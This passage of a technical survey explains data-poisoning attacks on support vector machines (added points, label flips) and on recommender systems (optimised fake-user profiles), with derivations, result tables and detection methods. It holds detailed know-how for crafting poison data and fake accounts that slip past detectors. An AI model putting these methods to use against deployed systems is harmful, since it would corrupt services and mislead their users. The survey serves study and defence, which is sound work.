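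An attack on a linear SVM therefore needs a limit on the features as well as on the number of points. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues confine the attack point to a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each feature, as pixels already have. With an RBF kernel, no single point can add more than $C$ to any score, however far away it lies, and a very remote point has almost no effect on the scores of ordinary data.

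### Following the solution as the point moves

The 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues looks for the position $x_c$ of one added point, whose label $y_c$ the attacker has fixed in advance, that does the most harm. Harm here means the total hinge loss on a validation set:

$$L(x_c) = \sum_k \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k f(x_k)\big) = \sum_k \max(0, -g_k).$$

Counting misclassified validation points would be more direct, but the count changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The hinge loss has only a kink, where $g_k = 0$, and the attack avoids it by differentiating only the terms with $g_k < 0$. (Koh and Liang later smoothed the kink away for their own purposes.)

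Moving $x_c$ changes $L$ directly, because the attack point's kernel values change, and indirectly, because the machine is retrained. Biggio and colleagues compute the indirect effect by implicitly differentiating the optimality conditions. They assume the move is small enough that every training point stays in its group. Reserve points then keep a dual weight of 0 and error vectors keep a weight of $C$, so only the bias and the dual weights of the margin support vectors can change.

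Write $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$, and let the subscript $s$ stand for all the margin support vectors together. These must stay on the edge of the margin, so $g_s$ remains zero, and the sum of the $\alpha_i y_i$ must remain zero too. Differentiating both conditions with respect to one feature of the attack point gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & y_s^\top \\ y_s & Q_{ss} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \partial b \\ \partial \alpha_s \end{pmatrix} = -\,\alpha_c \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ \partial Q_{sc} \end{pmatrix}.$$

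This is a linear system with one unknown for each margin support vector and one for the bias. It holds exactly when the attack point is an error vector. If the point is on the margin, its own condition adds terms that the published derivation leaves out.

Solving the system and substituting the result into $g_k$ gives the gradient

$$\nabla L = -\,\alpha_c \sum_{k:\, g_k < 0} \left( M_k\, \frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_c} + \frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c} \right),$$

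$$M_k = -\frac{1}{\zeta}\Big( Q_{ks}\big(\zeta Q_{ss}^{-1} - \upsilon\upsilon^\top\big) + y_k \upsilon^\top \Big), \qquad \upsilon = Q_{ss}^{-1} y_s, \quad \zeta = y_s^\top Q_{ss}^{-1} y_s .$$

The second term in the sum is the direct effect on validation point $k$, and the term with $M_k$ is the effect of retraining. The paper and the 2014 chapter both print the gradient without the minus sign in front. This must be a mistake, since gradient ascent with the printed formula would reduce the loss.

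The kernel enters the calculation only through its derivatives. For a linear kernel, $\partial K(x_i, x_c)/\partial x_c$ is $x_i$, and for the RBF kernel it is $2\gamma K(x_i, x_c)(x_i - x_c)$. The attacker can therefore move the point in the original input space, pixel by pixel if the data are images. Earlier attacks on kernel methods produced points in the larger feature space that an attacker has no general way to turn back into images or messages.

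The complete attack runs as follows:

1. Copy a training point from the class under attack and give it the other class's label. For example, take an image of a 7 and label it 1.
2. Retrain the SVM with this point included.
3. Compute the gradient on the validation set, and move the point a short, fixed distance in that direction.
4. If the point has left the box, put it back on the edge.
5. Stop when the validation loss no longer rises by more than a small threshold. Otherwise return to step 2.

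The steps have to be short because the gradient is valid only while the groups stay the same, and it is hard to tell how far the point can move before they change. Trying several step lengths each time would require a new SVM solution for each length. For step 2, the attack updates the previous solution instead of solving from scratch, using an incremental method that Cauwenberghs and Poggio published in 2001.

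The starting point also matters, because the factor $\alpha_c$ multiplies the whole gradient. If the attack point becomes a reserve point, the gradient is zero and the attack stalls. Biggio and colleagues therefore recommend starting deep inside the attacked class's region, but even that may not be enough. In the example with ten points on each side, the genuine examples keep the boundary at 0 while the attack point lies anywhere between 0 and 18. The gradient is zero throughout that range, so an attack that began at 0.5 would stop immediately and never reach the damaging positions beyond 18. This problem is less likely with images of hundreds of pixels, since a hundred training points cannot fully determine hundreds of weights.

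### The gradient that Mei and Zhu printed

Mei and Zhu's attack on the wine classifier changes the features of every training point at once to bring the weights close to a target. They call the 2012 attack greedy because it changes one point at a time. Their method also depends on how $w$ responds to the data, but the formula they print is much simpler. If feature $j$ of a support vector $x_i$ increases by a small amount, the weight $w_j$ changes by $\alpha_i y_i$ times that amount, and no other weight changes.

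That would follow from $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$ if the dual weights stayed fixed while the data moved, but they generally change. With one example at −1, another at +1 and $C = 1$, the learned weight is 1 and both dual weights are ½. Moving the positive example to 1.1 widens the gap between the classes and lowers the learned weight to about 0.95, whereas the printed formula gives an increase to 1.05. For the attacker's point in the ten-and-ten example, the formula gives a steady fall in $w$, but $w$ does not change.

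The 2012 gradient includes the response of the margin support vectors, which the simpler formula omits. Mei and Zhu's own general method would have included it too, because it differentiates the parameters and the multipliers together. Their wine attack still reached its target, so either the approximation was good enough for those data or their program used a fuller formula than the paper shows.

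### From two dimensions to handwritten digits

Biggio and colleagues first tried their attack on two-dimensional data drawn from two Gaussian distributions with centres three units apart. The training set had 25 points per class and the validation set had 500. With only two dimensions, they could check the result by brute force, training an SVM with the attack point at each position in a square and plotting the damage. The gradient attack reached a good local maximum with both kernels. With the linear kernel, it ended in a corner of the box. With the RBF kernel, it reached the position that gave the highest classification error in the square, though they call this incidental because the attack maximises the hinge loss rather than the classification error.

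The next experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. A linear SVM with $C = 1$ learned from 100 images to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. The attacker knew all 100 and had another 500 for validation. In the runs shown in the paper, a single attack image raised the test error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. Each attack began with a mislabelled copy of a real image, so the error at the first step shows the effect of one ordinary label mistake, which was far smaller than that of the optimised image.

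These runs are not typical. Biggio and colleagues explain in their 2014 chapter that each is the best of five attempts from different starting images. A real attacker could also keep the best of five attempts, so the runs are a fair test of what one point can do, but they don't show the average effect. In a separate experiment, they added several points one after another, without restarts, and averaged the results over many random training sets. The error reached 15–20% when the added points made up 4–6% of the training data. Results varied widely between runs, which they attribute to the small training and validation sets.

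The main reason for caution is that the training set is small. With only 100 images, one added image is about 1% of the data, and at 784 pixels per image the classifier has nearly eight times as many weights as training examples. MNIST has roughly 12,000 training images for each of these pairs. The one-dimensional calculation suggests that a point confined to a box has less effect as genuine examples accumulate, but real digits are messier than two clusters, and the experiments do not show how quickly the effect shrinks.

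The attack images also look odd. The bottom of the 7 straightens until it resembles a 1, the lower part of the 9 grows rounder like an 8, and a ring of noise resembling a 0 appears around the 4. These changes make the false labels a little more believable, but the images are blurred, and the attacker's objective doesn't include making them look natural. Someone who inspected a hundred training images would have a good chance of spotting an attack image.

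Biggio and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They call it generally unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the training data, and they leave attacks planned on surrogate data for later work. Their attacker also chooses the label of the added point, whereas a spammer has to rely on the filter's users to apply it. An attacker can turn computed features directly into an image of a digit, but for spam would have to write an email that produces the computed features, a problem they leave open. They also optimise multiple points one at a time, although choosing them jointly might do more harm.

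### Flipping labels instead of adding points

An attacker who cannot add points may still be able to corrupt the labels of existing ones, for instance by submitting false reports to a spam filter that learns from its users. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, studied this attack a year before the one with added points. Their method generates many candidate sets of labels to flip and keeps the set that causes the highest error. It tends to choose points that the clean machine classifies with confidence. Such a point is usually a reserve point with no influence, but flipping its label puts it deep on the wrong side of the boundary, where it is likely to become a support vector. The method also coordinates the flips in the two classes so they rotate the boundary in the same direction.

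Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, replaced random candidates with an optimisation called ALFA. It looks for a set of altered labels on which the original machine has a high loss and the retrained machine has a low one. A machine that fits such labels well is likely to do badly on the true ones. ALFA treats each flip as a fraction between 0 and 1. It alternates between choosing the flips with a linear program while the machine is fixed and finding the machine by ordinary SVM training while the flips are fixed. After five to ten rounds, the attacker flips the labels with the largest fractions.

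This takes about three seconds for 300 training points but does not guarantee the best set of flips. An exhaustive search for the best 20 flips, among more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ combinations, was abandoned after a month.

On artificial data with 100 training points, flipping 20 labels chosen by ALFA raised the error of an RBF machine from 3.2% to 32.4% when the true boundary was a straight line, and from 5.1% to 40.8% when it was a parabola. Twenty random flips hardly changed the error. A second experiment, on ten public data sets, measured the percentage of labels an attacker must flip to raise the error to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The table gives the results for four of these sets with 300 training points. "Furthest" is a simple attack that flips the points furthest from the boundary.

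| Data set | Linear: random | Linear: furthest | Linear: ALFA | RBF: random | RBF: furthest | RBF: ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 36.9 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| acoustic | 42.5 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 22.6 | 13.7 | 7.8 |
| a9a | 44.5 | 26.7 | 29.9 | 36.1 | 20.4 | 14.1 |
| satimage | 46.4 | 30.6 | 22.3 | 43.4 | 30.3 | 23.3 |

ALFA's advantage is clear for the RBF kernel. The paper's text says that ALFA also needs the fewest flips for the linear kernel, but its figures for 300 points show that the furthest-first rule needed fewer on four of the ten sets. The RBF machine already misclassified more than a third of the covtype test points before any flips, which helps explain the low percentage of flips needed there. For most of the data sets, ALFA had to flip a larger percentage of labels with the RBF kernel as the training set grew. On acoustic, the percentage rose from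 2.9% for 100 points to 7.8% for 300. With the linear kernel, it stayed roughly constant.

The two groups later worked together on *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022), which compared ALFA with an improved version of the 2011 method and two new attacks. One of the new attacks lets the labels take values between −1 and 1 and uses the same differentiation as the 2012 attack, with labels in place of features. The paper prints the sign of the hinge-loss gradient correctly. The other new attack builds groups of flips that work well together. It often did the most damage but took much longer to run. On five real data sets, with 500 training samples and carefully tuned machines, flipping 20% of the labels brought the error close to 50% for all four attacks. Random flips and the simple distance rules hardly reached 30%.

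These results also complicate the case for the RBF kernel as a defence. Earlier theory had recommended bounded kernels such as the RBF because they limit the influence of any one point. This helps against a point placed very far from the rest, but an attacker who flips labels leaves the features unchanged and reverses the influence of points that are already close to the others. On parabolic data, flipping 10% of the labels raised the error of an SVM with an RBF kernel from 2.5% to 21.75%. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues suggest that non-linear kernels may even increase the damage, since a few flips can bend a flexible boundary more easily than they can turn a straight one. The 2011 paper had proposed a correction to the kernel matrix that makes an SVM more robust to label noise. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert attacked an SVM with this correction and found that it withstood random flips but was still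 badly damaged by ALFA.

Finding the worst flips is NP-hard in general, but one special case is easy. If $C$ is small enough, every dual weight equals the cap, and the score of a test point is a sum of fixed contributions, one from each training label. The attacker can then change that one prediction with the fewest flips by flipping the labels that contribute most to it, largest first, until the sum changes sign. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) proves that this greedy attack is optimal and uses it to compute exact certificates. The earlier attacks on overall accuracy are not guaranteed to be optimal. The papers on them also assume an attacker who knows the whole training set and, in the experiments, can flip any label as easily as any other, though in practice a spammer may control only the labels of messages sent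 to his own accounts.

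## How can fake users steer a matrix-factorisation recommender?

Anyone who can open an account on a shopping or film site can add to the data its recommender learns from. Unlike a spammer, a fake customer also supplies the labels, because the recommender learns to predict ratings. Each account can contribute many ratings, and the attacker can choose them for their combined effect.

The data form a matrix $M$ with a row for each user and a column for each item. The entry $M_{ij}$ is user $i$'s rating of item $j$, and most entries are missing. One version of MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, has 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users, so about half a per cent of the matrix is filled. The recommender predicts the missing ratings and suggests the items with the highest predictions.

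Matrix factorisation assumes that a few factors explain most differences in taste. It gives each user $i$ a short vector $u_i$ and each item $j$ a short vector $v_j$, and predicts the rating $u_i^\top v_j$. If the two numbers in each vector stood for action and romance, someone with the vector $(1, -1)$ would like action films and dislike romances. (Learned factors rarely have such neat meanings.) Training minimises

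$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} \big(M_{ij} - u_i^\top v_j\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_i \|u_i\|^2 + \sum_j \|v_j\|^2\Big),$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of ratings that exist. This objective is not convex, because it multiplies unknown user vectors by unknown item vectors. But if the item vectors are fixed, finding each user's vector is an ordinary ridge regression, and the same holds the other way round. *Alternating minimisation* therefore solves for all the user vectors, then for all the item vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. It may stop at a local minimum.

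*Nuclear-norm minimisation* avoids this problem by working with the whole matrix of predictions $X$. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each a list of user scores multiplied by a list of item scores, and the singular values measure their strengths. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. Penalising it sets many singular values to zero, much as LASSO sets weights to zero, so only a few patterns remain. The optimisation problem is convex, but solving it takes much more computation.

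### Shilling by hand

Attackers used fake profiles long before anyone optimised them. Researchers call this shilling, after the shill who poses as a satisfied customer. Shyong Lam and John Riedl proposed an attack in 2004 in which each fake user gives the target item a high rating and gives average ratings to some randomly chosen items, called fillers. The fillers make the account look ordinary and connect it to real users. Later attackers chose popular fillers, as in the "bandwagon" attack, because these connect a fake account to more people. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) implements this attack by taking a tenth of the fillers from the most popular tenth of the items and the rest from the other items.

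Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, point out that hand-made fake profiles resemble one another and form clusters that standard methods can find. The attacker also does not know how close a hand-made profile comes to the best one.

### Choosing the ratings by gradient

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, replaced the recipes with a bilevel optimisation problem. The attacker's budget limits the number of fake users to a fraction of the real ones, the number of items each fake user can rate to $B$, and the ratings to the range $[-\Lambda, \Lambda]$. The attacker knows all the real ratings, the learning algorithm and its settings.

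In an availability attack, the attacker wants to disturb the predictions for real users as much as possible. If $\bar M$ holds the predictions without the attack and $\hat M$ the predictions after it, the goal is to maximise

$$R^{\text{av}} = \sum_{(i,j)\notin\Omega} \big(\hat M_{ij} - \bar M_{ij}\big)^2 .$$

The availability objective $R^{\text{av}}$ measures how far the predictions move, which is not necessarily how much worse they become. In an integrity attack, the attacker picks a set of items $J_0$, gives each a weight $w_j$, and maximises $R^{\text{in}} = \sum_i \sum_{j\in J_0} w_j \hat M_{ij}$. A positive weight promotes an item and a negative one demotes it. A hybrid attack maximises $\mu_1 R^{\text{av}} + \mu_2 R^{\text{in}}$. With $\mu_1 = -1$ and $\mu_2 = 1$, for example, the attacker promotes an item while disturbing the other recommendations as little as possible, to leave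 what Li and colleagues call a "light trace".

Choosing which items to rate is a combinatorial problem, so the basic attack picks $B$ items at random for each fake user and optimises only the ratings. It uses the same loop of retraining and gradient steps as Mei and Zhu, and clips the ratings to the allowed range after each step.

For alternating minimisation, the gradient comes from implicit differentiation. Write $\tilde u_i$ and $\tilde M_{ij}$ for the vector and ratings of fake user $i$. At the optimum, the vector of item $j$ satisfies

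$$\lambda v_j = \sum_{\text{real } i} \big(M_{ij} - u_i^\top v_j\big)u_i + \sum_{\text{fake } i} \big(\tilde M_{ij} - \tilde u_i^\top v_j\big)\tilde u_i ,$$

where the sums run over the users who rated the item. If the user vectors stay fixed, differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial \tilde M_{ij}} = A_j^{-1}\,\tilde u_i, \qquad A_j = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{real } i} u_i u_i^\top + \sum_{\text{fake } i} \tilde u_i \tilde u_i^\top .$$

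A fake rating thus moves the item's vector in a direction that depends on the fake user's vector, and moves it less if many people have rated the item. Li and colleagues write $u_i$ instead of $\tilde u_i$ in the derivative, but this must be a mistake, since the rating belongs to the fake user.

A more serious problem is that they set the derivative of the real users' vectors to zero, reasoning that real ratings do not change. But a real user's vector is fitted to the vectors of the items that user has rated, so when a fake rating moves one of those items' vectors, the user's vector moves too. That in turn moves the vectors of every other item the user has rated. The printed gradient describes a recommender that updates its item vectors only once, whereas the real one keeps updating both user and item vectors until they converge.

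In a pure integrity attack, the printed formulas give a gradient of zero for every filler rating. The goal depends only on the real users' vectors, which the formulas hold fixed, and on the target items' vectors, which the formulas treat as depending only on ratings of those items. The fillers therefore keep their random starting values, even though they help determine $\tilde u_i$ and hence the effect of the fake user's rating of the target.

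### One fake user against ten real ones

Suppose there is a single factor and $\lambda = 1$. Ten real users, all with factor 1, have rated an item 0. The item's factor is then 0, and so is its predicted rating for each of them. An attacker adds one fake user with factor 1, who rates the item 2. With the user factors fixed, the item's factor becomes

$$v = \frac{10 \times 0 + 1 \times 2}{1 + 11} = \frac{2}{12},$$

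so each real user's prediction rises by about 0.17. The gradient is 1/12 per unit of rating, which gives the same answer.

The effect depends on how many real ratings the item has. With a thousand ratings of 0 instead of ten, one fake user raises the prediction by 0.002, and it would take about a hundred fake users to raise it by 0.18. If nobody has rated the item, one fake user raises the prediction by a point.

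To see the missing part of the gradient, suppose that all eleven users have also given 1.25 to each of four popular items, whose factors stay at 1. These ratings alone would give every user a factor of 1. If the recommender keeps adjusting the users' factors as well as the target item's, the fake user's factor rises to about 1.06 because it is also fitted to the high rating. The real users' factors fall slightly, and their predictions for the target item settle at 0.176 instead of 0.167. This difference is small, but it may be larger in a large recommender, which has many more connections between users and items.

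### Passing for a normal user

Real people do not rate films at random, so fake users who do are easy to spot. Li and colleagues therefore devised a version of the attack that imitates normal users. It starts from a normal distribution for each item's ratings, with the mean $\xi_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ found among real users. It then draws the fake ratings from a distribution proportional to

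$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{i,j} \frac{(\tilde M_{ij} - \xi_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2} + \beta R\Big),$$

where $R$ is the attacker's goal. A small $\beta$ keeps the ratings close to normal, and a large one favours damage. If $R$ increases by $g$ for each unit of a particular rating, and nothing else matters, that rating follows a normal distribution whose mean has moved from $\xi_j$ to $\xi_j + \beta\sigma_j^2 g$. The attack therefore exaggerates most where real users disagree most, since an unusual rating is least conspicuous there.

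Sampling from this distribution exactly is infeasible because each evaluation of $R$ requires retraining. The attack approximates it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step. The noise makes the ratings vary across plausible values instead of settling at a single maximum. At the end, the attack keeps only the $B$ ratings furthest from zero for each fake user. The formula for $\xi_j$ divides by the number of all users, so if missing ratings count as zero, this step also favours films that many people have rated.

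### The MovieLens experiments

Li and colleagues tested both versions on the 20 million MovieLens ratings, shifted to a scale from −2 to 2. For integrity attacks, they picked a film at random from those with an average predicted rating of about 0.8. They tried four goals: disturbing the predictions, disturbing them while demoting the film, promoting the film, and promoting it while leaving a light trace. Their baseline was fake users who gave random ratings to random films. To save computation, they tested nuclear-norm minimisation on only 1,000 users and 1,700 films.

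Both attacks disturbed predictions more than the baseline did, and the plain attack disturbed them slightly more than the imitating one. To check whether the fake users could be detected, Li and colleagues used a paired t-test to compare the films that real and fake users rated. The difference was significant for the plain attack, with a p-value below 0.05. For the imitating attack with $\beta = 0.6$, the p-value was about 0.7, meaning that chance alone would often produce a difference as large as the one observed.

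A high p-value means only that the t-test found no clear difference between the fake and real users. The fake users may still be detectable, because a t-test compares averages, and deviations in opposite directions can cancel. Li and colleagues also chose $\beta$ partly by watching the p-value, so a good result on the same test is less surprising. Their distribution treats each film's rating as independent before the attacker's goal is included, whereas real people who like one film tend to like similar ones. Matrix factorisation depends on such correlations, and a defender can look for accounts that lack them, as Li and colleagues suggest.

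In the published NIPS reviews of *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016), several of the six reviewers objected that no real attacker would know all the ratings or the exact algorithm. One asked why choosing the rated items at random did not weaken the attack. The most expert reviewer called the baseline a "strawman", because someone who wants to promote a film would at least rate it highly. This reviewer also noticed that the optimised attacks caused little more disturbance than random ratings until fake users made up 10% or even 15% of the data. On the full MovieLens data, 10% would be about 13,800 accounts.

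After reading the authors' response, this reviewer agreed that security researchers have good reason to study worst cases, because a system shouldn't rely on the attacker's ignorance and the average case can be no worse than the worst. That answers the objection about the attacker's knowledge, but not the ones about the baseline and the number of accounts. A worst-case analysis also has to find the worst attack, and an analysis that uses random fillers and an incomplete gradient probably doesn't.

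### Getting into the top ten

A higher predicted rating is of little use to a seller if the item still ranks too low to be recommended. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, therefore maximised the hit ratio, the fraction of real users whose list of ten recommendations includes the target. Because the hit ratio changes in jumps, they used a smooth loss that compares the target's predicted rating with that of each item already on the list. The competitors' predicted ratings then affect the loss too, and the gradient for filler items is no longer always zero. However, the optimisation only selects the filler items, and the attack draws their ratings from a normal distribution around each item's average. Fang and colleagues still treat the real users' vectors as fixed.

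Fang and colleagues also restricted the loss to the 400 users whose ratings most affect predictions for the target, estimating each user's effect with influence functions. They chose these users with a greedy search and proved that it achieves at least 63% of the best possible total influence. The search is exactly optimal, because they define a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences, so it selects the 400 users with the largest influences.

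The table gives hit ratios, in per cent, on 504,713 ratings from the review site Yelp. In the "filtered" columns, a classifier first removed the accounts it labelled as fake.

| Attack | 0.5% fakes | 0.5%, filtered | 1% fakes | 1%, filtered | 5% fakes | 5%, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Li, plain | 16.2 | 0.6 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 64.4 | 40.8 |
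| Li, imitating | 17.6 | 2.8 | 41.0 | 15.9 | 64.3 | 42.2 |
| Fang, all users | 23.0 | 4.3 | 43.2 | 17.7 | 68.1 | 44.9 |
| Fang, influential users | 22.6 | 4.7 | 44.2 | 18.3 | 68.1 | 45.0 |

Most of the improvement over Li's attacks comes from the new objective, since selecting influential users adds at most one percentage point. The filtered columns also qualify the t-test result, because although the imitating attack survives filtering better than the plain one, the classifier still removes more than half of its effect with 1% fake users. This classifier had an advantage, since Fang and colleagues trained it on 800 fake users made by the same attack.

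The hit ratios are very high because, as in the one-factor example, the attacker only has to outweigh the target item's own ratings. The Yelp data set has 11,534 users, so 1% is about 115 fake accounts, all of which give the target the top rating. An item has only 20 ratings on average, so the fake ratings outnumber the real ones by more than five to one for a typical target.

### Following the whole chain of effects

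Tang, Wen and Wang showed that earlier attacks, including those of Li and Fang, either estimated the gradient or counted only the direct effect of the fake data, with the user vectors held constant. To include the missing part of the gradient, they recorded every step of the surrogate's training and applied the chain rule backwards through all of them, a method called unrolling. Unrolling requires memory for a copy of the parameters at each step, so they also tried unrolling only the last few steps.

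On artificial data with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items, unrolling all 100 training steps put the target item on the top-ten lists of 56.8% of real users, compared with 36.8% for unrolling only five. When the surrogate was a small neural network instead, partial unrolling worked better than the full gradient. Tang and colleagues suggest that a little error in the gradient helps the search escape poor local optima, as noise does in ordinary training.

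They then attacked recommenders that the attacker had not modelled, using check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing service. The processed data had 13,100 users, and the attack added 131 fake ones to promote five venues at once. Profiles optimised with unrolling transferred to most of the other recommenders, while those optimised with the older gradient usually did much worse, even though both methods optimised the profiles against matrix factorisation.

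The venue's popularity made a large difference. When the victim model was matrix factorisation, the share of users who saw one of five popular venues in their top fifty rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. For five venues from the less popular half, it rose from 0.05% to 1.8%, a larger proportional increase, but these venues still reached far fewer users. Unpopular venues are hard to promote here because Gowalla records visits instead of ratings. The recommender treats every venue a user has not visited as weak evidence of dislike, so an obscure venue starts with thousands of zeros.

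### Deep recommenders and hidden models

Huang and colleagues attacked a recommender that combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. The attack creates fake users one at a time. For each one, it trains a copy of the recommender with the new user included, adjusts the copy towards the attacker's goal and picks as fillers the items the copy predicts this user would like most. After choosing a filler, it makes that item less likely to appear in later profiles, so the fake users differ from one another and connect the target to more items.

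Their random attack always includes the target item, unlike the baseline that the NIPS reviewer criticised, and this affected the results. On a million MovieLens ratings with 5% fake users, the hit ratio for random targets rose from 0.17% to 0.69% with random fillers, 0.80% with the bandwagon attack and 0.99% with the new attack. Li's plain attack raised it to only 0.60%. Li's attack was also slightly behind random fillers on a smaller music data set, though it beat them on 100,000 MovieLens ratings. It was not designed for a neural network, but there is little reason to use an optimised attack where random fillers work better.

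Attacks have improved, but their effects remain modest when the attacker doesn't know the recommender. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on five recommenders trained on MovieLens data from 6,014 users. The attackers saw all the real data, but planned every attack on one matrix-factorisation model. They added about 60 fake users (1%) to promote five films. The table gives the percentage of real users who had at least one of these films in their top twenty recommendations.

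| Attack | Matrix factorisation | BPR | LightGCN | SGL | SimGCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 2.94 | 4.17 | 1.71 | 1.52 |
| Random fillers | 6.20 | 2.96 | 4.16 | 1.75 | 1.59 |
| Li, plain | 6.72 | 2.98 | 4.34 | 1.91 | 1.80 |
| Tang | 7.43 | 3.33 | 4.91 | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| Tang, with Xie's method | 7.83 | 4.34 | 6.42 | 2.29 | 2.34 |

BPR is a factorisation model that learns to rank items, and the last three are neural networks that treat users and items as a graph. Against the model used to plan it, Li's attack gained 0.58 percentage points, so 60 fake accounts got one of the films shown to about 35 more people. Against BPR it gained 0.04 points, or about two people, well within the variation between runs. These results are far below the 41.6% on Yelp, although both attacks used 1% fake users. In the MovieLens experiment a film has 70 positive interactions on average and, as with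 Gowalla, the model counts a missing interaction against the film.

Xie and colleagues improve an attack's transfer from the attacker's surrogate model to the target recommender. After training the surrogate, they shift its parameters a short distance in the direction that hurts the attack most, then choose fake profiles that work even on the shifted model. The method adds little computation and can strengthen any of the gradient attacks they tested. Against LightGCN, it raised the gain of Tang's attack from 0.74 to 2.25 points.

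They also offer a theoretical bound, but it assumes that the victim's parameters are close to the surrogate's. There is little reason to expect this, because rotating all the user and item vectors together leaves every prediction unchanged, so two recommenders can make identical predictions with very different parameters. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the bound is.

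### Working with a handful of accounts

Even 1% of users is a large number on a platform with millions, so *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to use only 0.1% or 0.05% fake users. The attack promotes the target through a *trigger item* that is easy to promote to the intended audience. To choose the trigger, it runs one round of optimisation on each candidate and picks the one that responds best. The fake users then interact with both the trigger and the target, so the recommender learns to associate the two, and promoting the trigger also promotes the target.

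In a test on Amazon book data against a matrix-factorisation model, ten fake users raised the target's hit ratio in the top twenty from zero to 1.14% among a group of users with similar tastes. Five fake users raised it to 0.38%, while Tang's attack left it at zero in both cases. With a random audience, the hit ratio with ten fake users was 0.40%.

The hit ratios for the similar users are all multiples of 0.0952%, or one in 1,050, so 1.14% is probably only twelve people and 0.38% four. The data are sparse, averaging about eight interactions per book, so ten coordinated accounts can easily outweigh them. On MovieLens, where films have hundreds of ratings, three fake users raised the hit ratio from 5.36% to 6.51%, while Tang's attack reached 5.57%. Mao and colleagues warn that results on public data sets are weak evidence about commercial platforms, which also check for bots and limit the number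 of accounts.

Other recent attacks need less knowledge of the victim. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), the attacker builds the fake profiles over several rounds and learns from the recommendations the fake accounts receive. This requires no access to the model, but the accounts must stay active long enough to collect the feedback. *AlignPoison* (2026) extends poisoning to generative recommenders, which produce the next recommendation from a user's history much as a language model produces the next word. The attacker can add only interaction histories, and ties the target to a trigger, which is a popular item by default.

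### Finding the fake users

Optimised fake profiles are harder to detect than hand-made ones, but they can still be detected. Tang and colleagues found that their fake users visited popular and unpopular venues in nearly the same proportions as real users. The fake users also blended in when plotted by their vectors in the matrix-factorisation model the attacker had used to plan the attack, but they formed a suspicious cluster in a different model trained on the same data. A defender can therefore train a second kind of recommender, look for clusters in it, and examine the neighbours of any account confirmed as fake.

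Huang and colleagues tested a detector that computes statistics from each user's ratings and classifies the user as real or fake. It worked well against the older attacks but classified about 30% of the fake users from their own attack as real. These undetected users were enough for their attack to still outperform the others.

Mao and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake user a higher suspicion score than a random real one. Random guessing gives 0.5. An existing detector, which spreads suspicion through the graph of users and items, had an AUC of at most 0.22 against their attack, meaning it usually rated fake users as less suspicious than real ones. A defender who knew this could reverse the suspicion scores and reach an AUC of at least 0.78.

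They also tried a simple detector that checks how often the items in a profile normally occur together. With 0.1% fake users, all with both the trigger and the target in their profiles, the detector's AUC was 0.72 and the attack's hit ratio was 0.74%. When only 30% of the fake users had both items, the AUC fell to 0.61 and the hit ratio to 0.40%. For Tang's attack, the AUC was 0.60 and the hit ratio 0.31%, so the new attack lost most of its advantage when it was made harder to detect. Even a detector with an AUC of 0.72 would be a poor basis for banning people, because with one fake account per thousand real ones, most of the accounts it flagged would probably be genuine.

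Attackers and defenders have both turned to generative models. Qiao, Chen and Yuan (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, produce fake users with a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images. It learns what real profiles look like as a whole, whereas Li's imitation started from a separate average for each item. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SemanticShield*, detect fake users with the help of item titles and descriptions, which most earlier detectors ignored. A behavioural check that takes little compute first picks out suspicious users, and a language model then assesses whether each user's choices make sense together. They tested the detector on six kinds of attack and on attacks it had not seen before. An attacker who picks fillers only for their effect on the recommender has no reason to make them a believable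 set of purchases, so this kind of detector adds a constraint that the attacks described here did not have to meet.

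## How do influence functions find and alter the training points that matter?

Statisticians studied how much a fitted model depends on each data point long before anyone exploited this dependence. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much a single observation contributes to a least-squares fit. It combines how badly the model fits the observation with how unusual the observation's features are.

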